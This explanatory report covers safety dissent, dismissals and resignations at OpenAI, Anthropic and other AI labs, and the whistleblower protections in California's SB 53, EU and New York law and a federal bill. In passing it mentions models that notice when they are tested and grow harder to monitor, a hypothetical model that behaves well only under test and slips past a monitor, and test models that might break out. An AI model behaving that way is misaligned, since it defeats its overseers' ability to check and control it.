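Later reporting better supports the letter's other concern, that OpenAI would give auditors much more limited access. Altman had promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. Mowshowitz was glad the programme existed but thought OpenAI appeared to be retreating from Altman's promise.

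Apollo Research, which has six people working inside OpenAI for four months, has explicit new rules for conversations with employees. OpenAI approves a list of employees in advance, and Apollo's assessors can ask to speak to more people. If someone who is not on the list contacts the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. They can publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

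Employees on the approved list now know they are allowed to talk to Apollo, whereas Korbak seems not to have known whether talking to METR was allowed. But an employee who is worried about a manager and isn't on the list can't consult the assessors without the company finding out. The arrangement also gives OpenAI more control over who talks to them.

### Did colleagues become less willing to speak?

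The dismissals could have had a chilling effect even if OpenAI had excellent reasons for all three, because colleagues could see only that people who worked closely with outside evaluators had suddenly gone. Korbak wrote that a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building. Staff later read that the company had apparently searched the three researchers' phones.

The direct evidence is the letter, in which Korbak and colleagues say the dismissals have made their former colleagues afraid to speak and to work as they had before. The three fired researchers probably heard this from friends at the company, who would know. But they do not say how many people told them, and those who stayed in touch are likely to be the most sympathetic. Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups "could be next, without being told why." This is quite a plausible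 prediction about how staff will reason, but it is not evidence of what they did.

There are also signs that people kept talking. Forlini described continuing controversy within OpenAI in the week after the dismissals became public. The employees who complained to Axios in late November did so anonymously, but insiders had often spoken anonymously before October too.

OpenAI could check whether its staff raised fewer safety concerns after the dismissals by comparing the three months before with the three months after, adjusting for incidents that would have produced a burst of reports anyway. Outsiders have a cruder measure, the share of an open letter's signers who stay anonymous. If the organisers of Pacing the Frontier circulated another letter now, and that share rose sharply at OpenAI but not at Anthropic or Google, the dismissals would be a likely cause.

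The researchers worried most about employees deciding not to call an outside expert informally, and neither comparison would detect this.

### Joshua Achiam's "risk to my whole career"

Fear of speaking up at OpenAI also predates the 2026 dismissals. In October 2025, Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small nonprofit that campaigned for California's AI safety law, wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI. The company was in a legal fight with Elon Musk and wanted to know whether he was behind some of its critics. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, responded publicly that the situation "doesn't seem great" and described saying so as "possibly a risk to my whole career". He added that OpenAI must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

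Achiam was a senior employee whose job was to keep OpenAI true to its mission, and his criticism was mild, but he still thought it might end his career. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, publicly defended the subpoenas, and Achiam stayed at the company.

In February 2026, four months later, OpenAI dissolved Achiam's seven-person team and gave him the title of "chief futurist". Achiam told the newsletter Platformer that the team's research was "wrapping up", according to Tech Brew (2026). OpenAI might well have dissolved the team even if Achiam had never posted anything, although the change could be seen as a punishment because he lost his team and gained a title with no obvious duties. OpenAI often dissolves teams like this one, and had already disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024 and the AGI Readiness team that October, as Gizmodo and The Next Web recount, in both cases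 when a leader left.

Other OpenAI employees have criticised the company in public and kept their jobs. Around the time of Achiam's post, Boaz Barak, who works on safety there, wrote that it was too early to congratulate the company on keeping the harms of other social apps out of Sora, its new video app. In 2026 Leo Gao and Aidan Clark, a vice president, publicly expressed worries about the AI race.

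Two Anthropic employees, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, went further in September 2026 by posting their warnings about human extinction. Neither is known to have suffered for it. Marks had written that many staff wanted a slowdown. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, called for one himself a few days later, so Marks was pressing for something Amodei was already moving toward. Hubinger's post was a harder test of Anthropic's tolerance, because he wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

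### What separates tolerated dissent from punished dissent

The known cases are few and skewed towards conflict, and all the dismissals described here were at OpenAI. OpenAI may be more likely to dismiss employees who raise concerns, or people who leave Anthropic or Google on bad terms may just have kept quieter.

| Case | What the person did | Who heard it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2023–24 | Criticised security in a memo, and separately shared an edited planning document | Board members, and three outside researchers | Warning, then dismissal |
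| Achiam, October 2025 | Criticised OpenAI's subpoenas | The public | Stayed, but lost his team four months later |
| Ryan Beiermeister, early 2026 | Opposed a product | Colleagues | Dismissal, for a reason OpenAI calls unrelated |
| Two OpenAI employees, 2026 | Warned of weak monitoring in tests | Executives | Executives overruled them |
| Hubinger and Marks, September 2026 | Described extreme risk and their employer's lack of a solution | The public | No known penalty |
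| Korbak, Balesni and Wang, 2026 | Disputed | Outside evaluators, in Korbak's and Balesni's cases | Dismissal |

Beiermeister, a safety executive, opposed OpenAI's plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT, and the company later fired her. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex, an accusation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. Her case is relevant to dissent only if OpenAI's account is wrong, which would mean that keeping her objection inside the company did not protect her.

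The risk of dissenting seems to depend more on what employees disclose than on how many outsiders they reach. Hubinger and Marks wrote publicly, while Aschenbrenner says he got a warning for writing to the board. The employees who spoke most freely in public were giving opinions or describing problems their companies had already admitted. OpenAI's complaints about Korbak, Balesni and Aschenbrenner concerned confidential information, though all three dispute that they shared any.

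Seniority explains less of the difference in outcomes. Achiam, Hubinger and Clark all held senior positions, and a company may hesitate to fire a well-known leader during a public argument. But Beiermeister was also an executive, and many junior employees signed the July letter under their own names. Senior support also didn't protect Balesni, if he is right that executives and board members backed his work.

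Companies have a good reason to treat opinions and confidential facts differently, since a rival can learn far more from the facts. The law mostly makes the same distinction and probably would not protect employees who share company secrets with a private safety group, according to a lawyer quoted by Nolan.

But opinions are also easier for executives to ignore. The two employees who warned about monitoring had a specific, checkable fact that could have helped prevent the break-in. If they had posted only that they were worried about AI safety, they would have run little risk, but nobody could have acted on the post. If employees conclude from the dismissals that only opinions are safe to share, outside evaluators will hear a lot about employees' fears and much less about which tests the company has stopped monitoring.

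## Why did staff worried about catastrophic risk leave?

The economist Albert Hirschman introduced the terms "voice" for speaking up and "exit" for leaving. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), he argued that an easy exit can weaken voice. One of his examples was the Nigerian railways, which gave poor service even though trucks were taking their customers. The shippers who cared most about service would have complained the loudest, but they were the first to switch to trucks. Public money covered the railways' losses, so managers could ignore the lost business.

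AI researchers can leave easily because rival companies compete to hire them. If the most worried people go first, a company loses the staff most likely to notice a danger and object to it. This happened to OpenAI when a group of senior people who worried about safety quit. They started Anthropic, a competitor, in 2021, as Huamani (2026) recalls in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*.

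A threat to leave can strengthen employees' objections if managers need those employees to stay. A few dozen safety researchers don't have the leverage that most of OpenAI's staff had in November 2023, when the board fired Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and Altman was back within days.

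Hirschman's third term, loyalty, is the attachment that makes people stay and argue for longer. It takes a particular form when nobody can escape the harm. Unlike a shipper who escapes bad trains by switching to trucks, a researcher who quits Anthropic is as exposed to an AI catastrophe as before. Hirschman saw that people in this position may stay because they fear the organisation would get worse without them, and that those who leave have a reason to keep arguing from outside.

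### Distrust and alarm

Hirschman's theory can support two rival predictions about whether candour from leaders would keep worried staff or drive them out. The distrust prediction is that staff leave when leaders withhold information, because they find out, stop believing the leaders and give up on voice, Hirschman's term for trying to change an organisation by speaking up. The alarm prediction is that staff leave when leaders are candid, because they learn how bad things look and want no part in it.

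If distrust is the main cause, we would expect people who leave to complain that leaders misled them or withheld information. If alarm is the main cause, we would expect them to describe a danger that their leaders openly acknowledged, and the most candid companies to lose the most people. Someone could also know the facts, believe the leaders are honest, and leave because they think the leaders made the wrong decision.

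Nearly all the evidence comes from what people chose to publish on their way out, or told reporters soon afterwards.

### Jacob Coxon's four months at Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher who had studied mathematics, worked on pretraining at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic in 2026. He resigned four months later, on September 8. Revkin (2026) reprinted the whole resignation thread in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*.

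Coxon used the thread to explain why people who think AI could kill everyone keep building it. At OpenAI, he wrote, many "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes." At Anthropic, people understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He thought this gamble "should not be launched from a private company's Slack."

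Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of hiding the danger from its staff. He told WIRED that the company was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI and that he did not believe it was currently cutting corners on safety (Gonzales, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Quits*). The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) similarly reported that he had called the safety work real but inadequate to the pressure on it.

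He worried about what that pressure would do later. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners", he said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop*. He also thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead. Meanwhile, the models were getting harder to monitor, and their awareness of being tested had become "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Axios described this trend, combined with the pressure to win, as his breaking point.

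Coxon left the industry, but he still thought coordination could work. He wrote that the attack on Hugging Face had made agreements between American labs more viable, though preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving model capabilities. He suggested to WIRED that Anthropic and OpenAI could start by limiting recursive self-improvement.

Leaving Anthropic cost Coxon money, because employees must stay six months before they own any of their shares and he quit after four. People who give up shares to deliver a warning probably believe it. He still held shares in OpenAI, which may have softened the loss, but he had also criticised OpenAI and had little reason to expect his post to raise OpenAI's value. The warning could still be wrong, and four months is a short time to judge a company.

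Coxon's departure is the strongest evidence for the alarm prediction. He had moved to Anthropic, where people talked most frankly about the danger and colleagues called the next year or two "crunch time for humanity", and he left within six months. But Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks knew at least as much about the danger, publicly agreed with much of what he wrote, and were staying. Coxon disagreed with them about whether Anthropic's fear of less careful rivals justified its taking part in the race.

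The resignation also encouraged employees who stayed to speak up, the opposite of what happened on the Nigerian railways. Within a day of Coxon's thread in September 2026, they began posting their own estimates of extinction risk. Hirschman found a similar effect late in life when he studied East Germany. For decades, critics who left for the West had weakened the opposition at home, but in 1989 the mass departures helped set off protests among those who stayed.

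A large audience does not make Coxon's reasons better than anyone else's. Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, while a very similar 2024 post by Jan Leike had drawn 6.1 million. Lichtenberg attributed the difference mostly to timing, since the public had turned against data centers between the two posts.

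### Earlier complaints, and one later one

Leike led alignment research at OpenAI and co-led its Superalignment team. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as quoted by Lichtenberg. He also wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Goldman and Kahn (2024) covered the departure in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. OpenAI had publicly pledged a fifth of its computing power to the team in 2023, but The New Yorker later reported that the team got only 1 to 2%, according to Tech Brew. Leike joined Anthropic later in May 2024, so he evidently objected more to how OpenAI was building the technology than to anyone building it.

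Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned the same spring. He said publicly that he no longer trusted the company's leaders to handle AGI safely, according to *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026), a history of the company on a personal blog. He told Vox that he had joined hoping OpenAI would behave more responsibly as it got closer to AGI, and that many staff slowly realized it wouldn't. His account resembles the distrust prediction, although he did not describe finding out a secret.

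Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on AGI readiness, left that October, partly because he thought the company's limits on what he could publish had become too tight (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial.

Tom Cunningham, an economist at OpenAI, made a related complaint in 2025. WIRED reported that in a parting message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company. The Greek Courier (2025), a blog, interpreted this as a warning that the line between research and lobbying was blurring. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in response that OpenAI should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research on them.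 Cunningham's subject was AI's effect on the economy, so his case is relevant to candour but only distantly related to catastrophic risk.

Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, left on February 9, 2026. He told colleagues in a letter, reprinted in his *Why I Left Anthropic*, that "the world is in peril" from several connected crises, and that people at the company "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". CNN (2026) found the letter's references to Anthropic vague, and the company pointed out that Sharma had not been its head of safety.

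In a footnote to the letter, Sharma said he had set out his concerns in two internal documents, one about strengthening Anthropic's safety mission through "internal transparency and accountability". He wanted to share them but said confidentiality agreements prevented it. He evidently thought Anthropic needed to be more open with its own staff, although he was proud of his recent work on internal transparency. Without the documents, outsiders can't tell what he thought staff were missing.

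David Robinson resigned from OpenAI less than a month after Coxon left Anthropic. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, Robinson described his former colleagues as smart people who "try to make good choices", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). But he objected to OpenAI's method of releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He argued that this "guarantees periodic failures" which grow as the systems become more capable, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

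| Who left | The complaint | What kind of complaint it was |
|---|---|---|
| Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Products came before safety, and his team lacked computing power | A decision made with the facts known, and a broken promise if the New Yorker's figure is right |
| Kokotajlo, OpenAI, spring 2024 | Lost trust that leaders would handle AGI responsibly | Closest to a broken promise |
| Brundage, OpenAI, October 2024 | Nobody is ready for AGI, and he could not publish freely | Limits on publishing |
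| Cunningham, OpenAI, 2025 | Research was turning into advocacy | Limits on publishing |
| Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | Pressure to set values aside | Unclear, with a hint of missing information |
| Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | The company understands the danger and races anyway | A decision made with the facts known |
| Robinson, OpenAI, October 2026 | Learning from failures is too dangerous with stronger systems | A decision made with the facts known |

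None of the seven complained mainly that leaders had hidden the size of the danger from them. Most had jobs that involved studying the danger, so it would have been hard to hide from them. Brundage and Cunningham did object to information being withheld from the public, and they wanted to share it themselves.

Departing staff can also leave their real reasons out of farewell messages. Ilya Sutskever, who led the Superalignment team with Leike and had voted to remove Altman, resigned the same week as Leike. He wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. He may have meant it, but at the time OpenAI's exit agreements discouraged former staff from criticising the company.

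### How many people left?

The best-known count of safety staff comes from Kokotajlo, who told Fortune in August 2024 that OpenAI had once had about 30 people working on the long-term safety of AGI and that only about 16 remained. He had left months earlier and was a critic of the company, and his count depends on whose work he regarded as long-term safety.

Still, if Kokotajlo was roughly right, ordinary turnover probably doesn't explain the departures. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in its *State of Talent Report* (2025) that 67% of OpenAI's hires were still there after two years. At that rate, a loss of about 18% a year, a group of 30 would lose five or six people in a year, and Kokotajlo's group lost about 14. But those people did not decide independently. The Superalignment team's two leaders left within days of each other and OpenAI then dissolved the team, so one dispute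 at the top may account for many of the 14 departures.

SignalFire's two-year figures for other companies were 80% for Anthropic, 78% for Google DeepMind and 64% for Meta. The firm invests in start-ups and uses its data on workers' careers to help them recruit, so it gains from publicity for that data. Its figures cover all employees, not only those worried about catastrophic risk, and they predate 2026. Anthropic was also small when the people in its figure joined. If it had hired 150 of them, chance could easily move the result by six percentage points, so the gap between Anthropic and Google DeepMind is not meaningful, though the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is harder to attribute to chance.

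There seems to be no comparable public figure for 2026, and the remarks reporters quote are easy to misread. Robinson wrote that after three and a half years he was "among the longest-tenured employees at the company", but that could reflect rapid hiring rather than mass departures. If OpenAI had 500 employees when he joined and 10,500 when he left, 95% of the staff would have been newer than he was even if nobody had quit.

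CNN reported that two of xAI's co-founders left within 24 hours of each other in February 2026, leaving only half of the founders at the company. The Future of Life Institute had found no discussion of extreme risks in xAI's corporate communications, so a company can lose many of its leaders without having alarmed them about catastrophic risk.

### Money, rivals and reorganisations

Shares affect when people leave as well as whether they do. Someone who loses faith in a company in March may wait until a block of shares vests in September, and by then others may attribute the departure to something that happened in August. Employees who have become rich can afford to leave for reasons of conscience or just to retire, so departures from a company that has recently gone public are particularly hard to interpret. Coxon's departure is easier to interpret because he left before he had anything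 to collect.

Other companies also hire people away. *OpenAI 2024-2025* reports that at least seven OpenAI researchers moved to Meta's superintelligence lab in the summer of 2025. Altman said Meta was offering signing bonuses of up to $100 million. Mark Chen told staff in a memo that it felt as if someone had broken into their home, and that OpenAI was reconsidering pay. Meta's leaders were publicly the most dismissive of existential risk, so people who went there probably didn't leave OpenAI because they were worried about it.

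A safety leader may leave simply to start a company. Lilian Weng, who ran safety systems at OpenAI until 2024, left and co-founded Thinking Machines Lab, according to WIRED. Her successor, Johannes Heidecke, left during the July 2026 reorganisation. The Financial Times article *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* lists his departure alongside those of Joshua Achiam, by then the chief futurist, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics. Bakalar left without a public announcement, as most people do, and people who leave this way could have any reason, from despair about AI to a better offer.

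Reorganisations can cause departures or result from them. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams after their leaders had left, but it dissolved Achiam's team before he left. Rosie Campbell, who had worked closely with Brundage, left soon after him and cited internal changes and doubts about being able to do safety work there, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI*. Brundage's resignation had helped bring about those changes.

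Reporters group these resignations with some that had other causes. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four prominent departures from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in about a week that February, and acknowledged that the reasons varied. Zoë Hitzig, one of the four, wrote a New York Times op-ed objecting to advertising in ChatGPT. In March, Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team, resigned over how the company handled its deal with the US Department of Defense, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026).

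### Which prediction do the cases favour?

Of the two explanations, I think the cases better support distrust, but the distrust came mostly from what leaders did. Leike and Kokotajlo saw OpenAI do less for safety than they had expected, and Brundage and Cunningham found they could not speak or publish as they wished. All four might have left even if leaders had shared all their risk estimates.

The prediction that alarming risk estimates drive staff away fits the evidence less well. Amodei shared his alarming estimate with Anthropic's staff in 2022, and the company still had the highest retention in SignalFire's figures. Nolan (2026) observed in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that departing researchers had aimed most of their public criticism at OpenAI. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because Anthropic's shares were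 rising fast, the company screens recruits for their beliefs, and people frightened by a 25% risk may never have applied.

These cases could understate how many employees would leave over catastrophic risk, because people don't resign over dangers their leaders have successfully kept from them. OpenAI and Anthropic have roughly 16,000 employees between them, and hundreds may be willing to leave if they heard everything their leaders know. A leader might take that as a reason to say nothing, but staff who would leave on learning the truth have the strongest claim to hear it.

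Departures can also mislead the leaders who remain. Suppose four members of a ten-person team put the risk of catastrophe at 30% and the other six put it at 5%, for an average of 15%. If three of the four worried people quit, the average falls to about 9%, even though nobody has changed their mind. A chief executive who saw only the two averages might conclude that the company's reassurances had persuaded the staff.

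## When can an employee report an uncertain risk to outsiders?

Suppose a researcher at a frontier developer thinks the next model has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The executives have seen the same test results, put the chance at 0.5% and decide to release the model. The researcher wants to warn someone outside the company who could stop the release, but the executives haven't lied or broken any law or rule, and both estimates are uncertain.

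Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, such as fraud. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), written by a group of academics for the state's governor, notes that a company could release a model in violation of its own safety policy without breaking the law. The researcher with the 5% estimate has even less wrongdoing to report, because the executives followed the policy. The report suggests that lawmakers consider protecting a wider range of disclosures.

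### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, contracts were an even bigger obstacle than the gaps in the law. OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million at stake. Someone who had signed could have broken the agreement by telling a reporter that OpenAI's leaders were too optimistic, even if they revealed no secrets.

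Vox published the terms in May 2024. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares. OpenAI dropped it and released most former employees from their promises. In July, insiders raised another problem, that the company's confidentiality agreements seemed to require staff to ask permission before taking concerns to regulators. OpenAI replied that it had never tried to prevent such reports, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

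Anthropic had also used non-disparagement agreements. It acknowledged that some had been unclear about whether signers could reveal that they had signed, and promised not to enforce the agreements against anyone raising safety concerns.

By late 2025, OpenAI had stopped using non-disparagement clauses except in mutual agreements, where the departing employee and the company each promise not to criticise the other. In a survey published as Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), the company acknowledged that it still had confidentiality clauses that could restrict some public disclosures. So a former employee can now usually share the 5% figure, but perhaps not the test results behind it.

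### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because such laws deal with lawbreaking and "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated", as quoted in CryptoSlate's *OpenAI, DeepMind insiders demand AI whistleblower protections*. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

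1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish critics by taking away pay or shares they have earned.
2. It will set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism, and let staff raise concerns with the public as well as those bodies, provided they protect trade secrets.
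4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

None of these principles requires anyone to have broken a law, so they would all cover the researcher. But the letter's signers did not describe a particular incident or dangerous model, or explain how serious a risk had to be before an employee could reveal confidential information. They also did not say when a process has "failed". If the board reads the researcher's report, discusses it for an hour and still prefers 0.5%, the researcher and the directors may disagree about whether the process has failed.

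Joshua Achiam of OpenAI publicly objected that the letter would let safety staff disclose confidential information whenever they judged it right, and such disclosures could be dangerous. The objection is strong against the fourth principle, especially if the evidence for the 5% includes a way around a safeguard. It is much weaker against the second, because a regulator or an independent expert could examine the evidence without publishing it. The signers had also accepted that staff should start with an adequate anonymous process once one existed. The letter describes no incidents, but people bound by confidentiality agreements could hardly have included them.

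### How California's law treats the 5%

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A frontier developer is a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it counts as large if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million the year before. If executives at one of these companies skip a test that the framework requires, an employee can now report that as a violation of law.

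The company also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are made reasonably and in good faith. Executives who honestly and reasonably believe the risk is 0.5% can therefore publish that figure. If they told staff 5% and the public 0.5%, an employee could report them. California's general whistleblower law protects all employees, not just safety staff, who report such violations to the government, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

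The researcher must rely on a different part of SB 53, which protects some employees who report a danger even if nobody has broken a law. It covers only people "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Someone who tests models for dangerous abilities almost certainly qualifies. An engineer who works on pretraining, as Jacob Coxon did, may not, and a contractor generally doesn't. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. The Institute for Law & AI thinks a court might read the definition broadly enough to include anyone who works on information security.

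A covered researcher needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety. The danger must come from a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The law sets no minimum probability. Suppose the catastrophe would kill 100,000 people:

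Researcher: 5% × 100,000 = 5,000 expected deaths

Executives: 0.5% × 100,000 = 500 expected deaths

A court that assessed danger in this way might find it substantial even on the executives' figure, so the researcher would not have to prove that 5% was the better estimate. But if the court asked whether a catastrophe was likely, it could find both figures too low. No judge seems to have ruled on this yet, so the researcher would have to decide whether to report without knowing which approach a court would take. The Institute for Law & AI worries that this uncertainty will deter people from reporting, because the harm from a new kind of AI risk is so hard to calculate.

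The word "specific" may be a bigger obstacle than the probability. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if it involves a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. "I think there's a 5% chance this ends badly" does not identify any of these. The researcher would have a much stronger case if they reported that the model behaves well only when it recognises a test, that the company's monitor missed this in a third of trials, and that there is therefore a 5% chance of the model escaping control and killing many people. A 5% chance that AI systems gradually persuade people to hand over power probably would not qualify, because gradual persuasion isn't a single incident.

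### Who may hear it, and what they can do

Under SB 53, a covered employee can report a danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. The law does not clearly protect a report to Congress, and it does not mention journalists or independent groups such as METR. It does not protect disclosures like Evan Hubinger's public risk estimate of more than 10%, even though Hubinger works on safety.

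A large developer must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. It must send the employee who made the report monthly updates on its investigation. Every quarter, it must show the reports and its responses to its officers and directors, leaving out any who are accused of wrongdoing in the report. Employees need only a good-faith belief to use this channel, but they need reasonable cause for that belief to be protected from retaliation. An employee who reports a sincere hunch may therefore have no legal protection if the company works out who sent it.

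The law helps the researcher more once a case reaches court. If the researcher shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have fired the researcher anyway for legitimate reasons. This could matter a great deal where the two sides dispute the motive, as they do over OpenAI's 2026 dismissals. A judge can also temporarily block the retaliation, and must consider the chilling effect on colleagues when deciding. A researcher who wins can recover legal fees. A costly lawsuit might deter the company more than the state's own penalty for retaliation, which is at most $10,000. The Institute for Law & AI considers that far too small to deter a company this rich.

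Even a fully protected report may not change the release. The attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken the law. Large developers regularly send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models to a different agency, the Office of Emergency Services. That office might therefore have the executives' estimate of 0.5% while the attorney general has the researcher's 5%. Both offices can pass reports on to lawmakers, the governor and federal agencies, but SB 53 does not require anyone to decide which estimate is better.

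### The same report in Europe and New York

The European Union's AI Act extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. The directive covers reasonable suspicions as well as proven breaches, and it protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe what they reported. They can go to an authority without telling their employer first. In November 2025, the EU launched a tool for reporting concerns about AI securely, according to Transformer.

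The researcher would still have to connect the 5% to a breach. The AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so the researcher could argue that the executives had done this inadequately. That argument might succeed if they had ignored a bad test result to reach 0.5%, but it would be much weaker if they had weighed all the evidence and found the pessimistic explanation less believable. The directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without technically breaking it, which might help in a borderline case.

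Unlike SB 53, the directive protects people who go public if they have already reported to an authority and it took no appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. Authorities normally have three months to respond, and the company could release the model long before then. If the researcher didn't wait, they would have to argue that a 5% chance of mass death is a "manifest" danger. I think that reading is reasonable, but it would be frightening to risk a career on it.

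New York protects employees and contractors mainly through a general labor law. It covers those who reasonably believe their employer's conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the conduct is legal. Significant harm to one person can be enough. Employees normally have to make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body, except in emergencies and some other cases. This is probably the best law in the United States for the researcher, because it has no 50-death threshold and isn't limited to safety staff.

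New York's newer RAISE Act is mostly about safety plans and incident reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) described it as similar to California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it was due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It could give employees more violations to report because it requires companies to follow published safety plans, but it would not settle an honest disagreement over whether a risk is 5% or 0.5%.

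### The bill in Congress

No equivalent federal law covers private AI companies. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. It was still a proposal in August, when Sayidali and colleagues argued for it.

The bill would protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Federal employees already have a similar protection, and courts have not required them to wait for a catastrophe before reporting. The bill would also stop companies from using contracts signed in advance to force disputes into private arbitration. Sayidali and colleagues gave the example of an employee who had seen that OpenAI's test models might break out and had warned a government body before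 the models reached Hugging Face. It is unclear whether current law would have protected that employee.

The researcher with the 5% estimate would have a stronger case under this bill than in California, because the bill has no 50-death threshold, but would still have to persuade a court that a 5% chance is a substantial danger. Iskander Haykel of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told Transformer that terms such as "public health" might not clearly cover more exotic risks, like those from AI persuasion.

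Congress could also weaken existing protections. In June 2026, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* reported on a House proposal to override state AI laws for three years. Depending on its final wording, such a law could suspend parts of SB 53 before any court had interpreted them.

According to The Information, AI companies have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets. Anthropic, however, supported one such law, SB 53.

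### What the companies promise

An employee who can't rely on the law may still be able to rely on company policy. The table draws on the companies' answers to the Future of Life Institute in late 2025, a policy OpenAI adopted in January 2026, and an account of Anthropic's published policy by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies.

| Company | Who receives a report | Anonymity | Would the 5% qualify? | Promised feedback |
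|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The compliance team, which can pass it to senior leaders or a board committee | A hotline that the company says hides identifying data | Yes, as an "AI safety concern" | Notice when the review ends |
| Anthropic | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report is about that officer | An outside company's reporting system | Not under the published policy, but yes according to the survey | No timetable in its survey answers |
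| Google DeepMind | Several options, including a board member and an outside third party | Yes, with technical protection | Yes | A reply in 7 days, an update in 30 and an outcome in 90 |
| xAI | A manager, the legal team or human resources | Yes, with no technical protection specified | No, only violations of law | No timetable |

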